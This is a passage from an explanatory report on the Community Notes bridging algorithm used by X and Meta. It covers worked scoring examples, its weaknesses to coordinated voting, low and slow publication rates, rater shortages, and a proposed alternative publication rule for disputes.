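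- Twenty people from one side all vote "helpful". The algorithm gives the ruling a viewpoint of 0.69, which explains 0.55 of the 0.8 by which each vote exceeds 0.2. That leaves 0.25, and the score is 0.25 × 20/28.97 = 0.17. The ruling fails.
- Ten people from each side all vote "helpful". Viewpoint explains nothing, and the score is 0.8 × 20/28.97 = 0.55. The ruling passes.
- Ten people from one side vote "helpful" and ten from the other vote "not helpful". The score is 0.21, and the ruling fails.

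In the first case, 200 voters from the same side would raise the score only to 0.19, so adding many voters from one side has almost no effect. A simple majority rule would have passed the ruling with 20 voters.

The defence works only against groups that the algorithm can recognise. The Oversight Board describes an expert's warning that contributors in some country might divide over memes or a football star instead of politics, and that the algorithm would then learn that division. Harrow's rivals could recruit 20 friends from both sides of it, and the algorithm would count their votes as broad agreement. Laprevotte also cites research in which accounts build a history that makes them look like opponents and then vote together. The Board adds that groups who disagree about most things may share a prejudice against a minority, and their agreement would then get a harmful note published.

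### How quickly and how often notes appear

The Oversight Board cites a study in which only 8.3% of the notes written on X between January 2021 and January 2025 were published, after an average delay of 26 hours. In another analysis, the average was 65.7 hours after the original post. Meta reported in September 2025 that it published about 6% of its notes.

X has since published more notes. In Laprevotte's data, 91,670 (10.7%) of the 857,256 notes written between November 2025 and August 2026 appeared. Miller and colleagues, who work on Community Notes at X's owner, report that the daily number of published notes rose by 86% in the year after AI programs joined. One program that the same team built wrote 52% of the notes published in June 2026. People still decided which notes to show, and the program deleted its own unpromising notes early to save them time.

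The shortage is now mostly of raters. A note needs about ten ratings in practice, and Miller and colleagues found that 54% of undecided notes have fewer. Laprevotte examined 529,847 undecided notes that had passed every main test except the score. About a third would pass the score test too if they received more ratings like those they already had. Among such notes at least 180 days old, 44% received no further ratings from qualified raters after the first day.

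Coverage is weakest on contested subjects. The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026) reports that NewsGuard found no note on 93.1% of the false claims it tracked before the midterm elections, and corrections on only 13 posts. Mantzarlis's *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking* (2026) reports that notes on Instagram covered 3% of the false posts that one fact-checking website had debunked. Mündges's *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like* (2026) points out that Meta's 1.4 million contributors had produced only about 50,000 notes.

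Notes can also disappear after publication. Chuai and colleagues followed 43,782 notes that X had displayed up to mid-2024, and 30.2% later lost their status and were no longer shown. Ratings increased sharply once a note became visible. People who usually agreed with its author added support, while those who usually disagreed added negative ratings. Notes about health and politics were more likely to disappear.

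Laprevotte proposes publishing a note when its ratings are at least as strong, on eight measures, as those of five notes that X has already published. On X's data, this would have added 35,945 notes, and notes published under both systems would have appeared a median of 0.9 hours earlier. The rule would also have made it harder to suppress notes but easier to get them published through manipulation. One established account could suppress 24.4% of the notes it targeted under X's present system, compared with 5.6% if the rule were added. Five such accounts could get 4.0% of their targets published under the present system, compared with 17.7% with the rule. Anyone designing a dispute process would have to decide which failure is worse. For an accusation against Harrow, it is wrongly publishing, and for a correction, it is wrongly suppressing.

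These delays rule out the bridging algorithm for Harrow's complaint, which one person can settle by reading an article. It is better suited to disputes about whether a source is reliable, because organised camps form in those disputes and a slow answer does less harm. Such disputes would also need an appeal process, and the Oversight Board found that Meta offered no way to appeal a published note. *Community Notes* (2025), a study of the programme in several languages, adds that bridging doesn't correct for what people leave out, a weakness Wikipedia shares.

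Most disputes would probably end undecided, as most notes do, so the rule for undecided cases would matter more than the threshold. If a source kept its old rating until the score reached 0.40, a tabloid with a good rating could keep it even if its defenders persuaded no one. If ten loyal readers voted "not helpful" against ten critics, the score would stay at 0.21 and the rating would not change.
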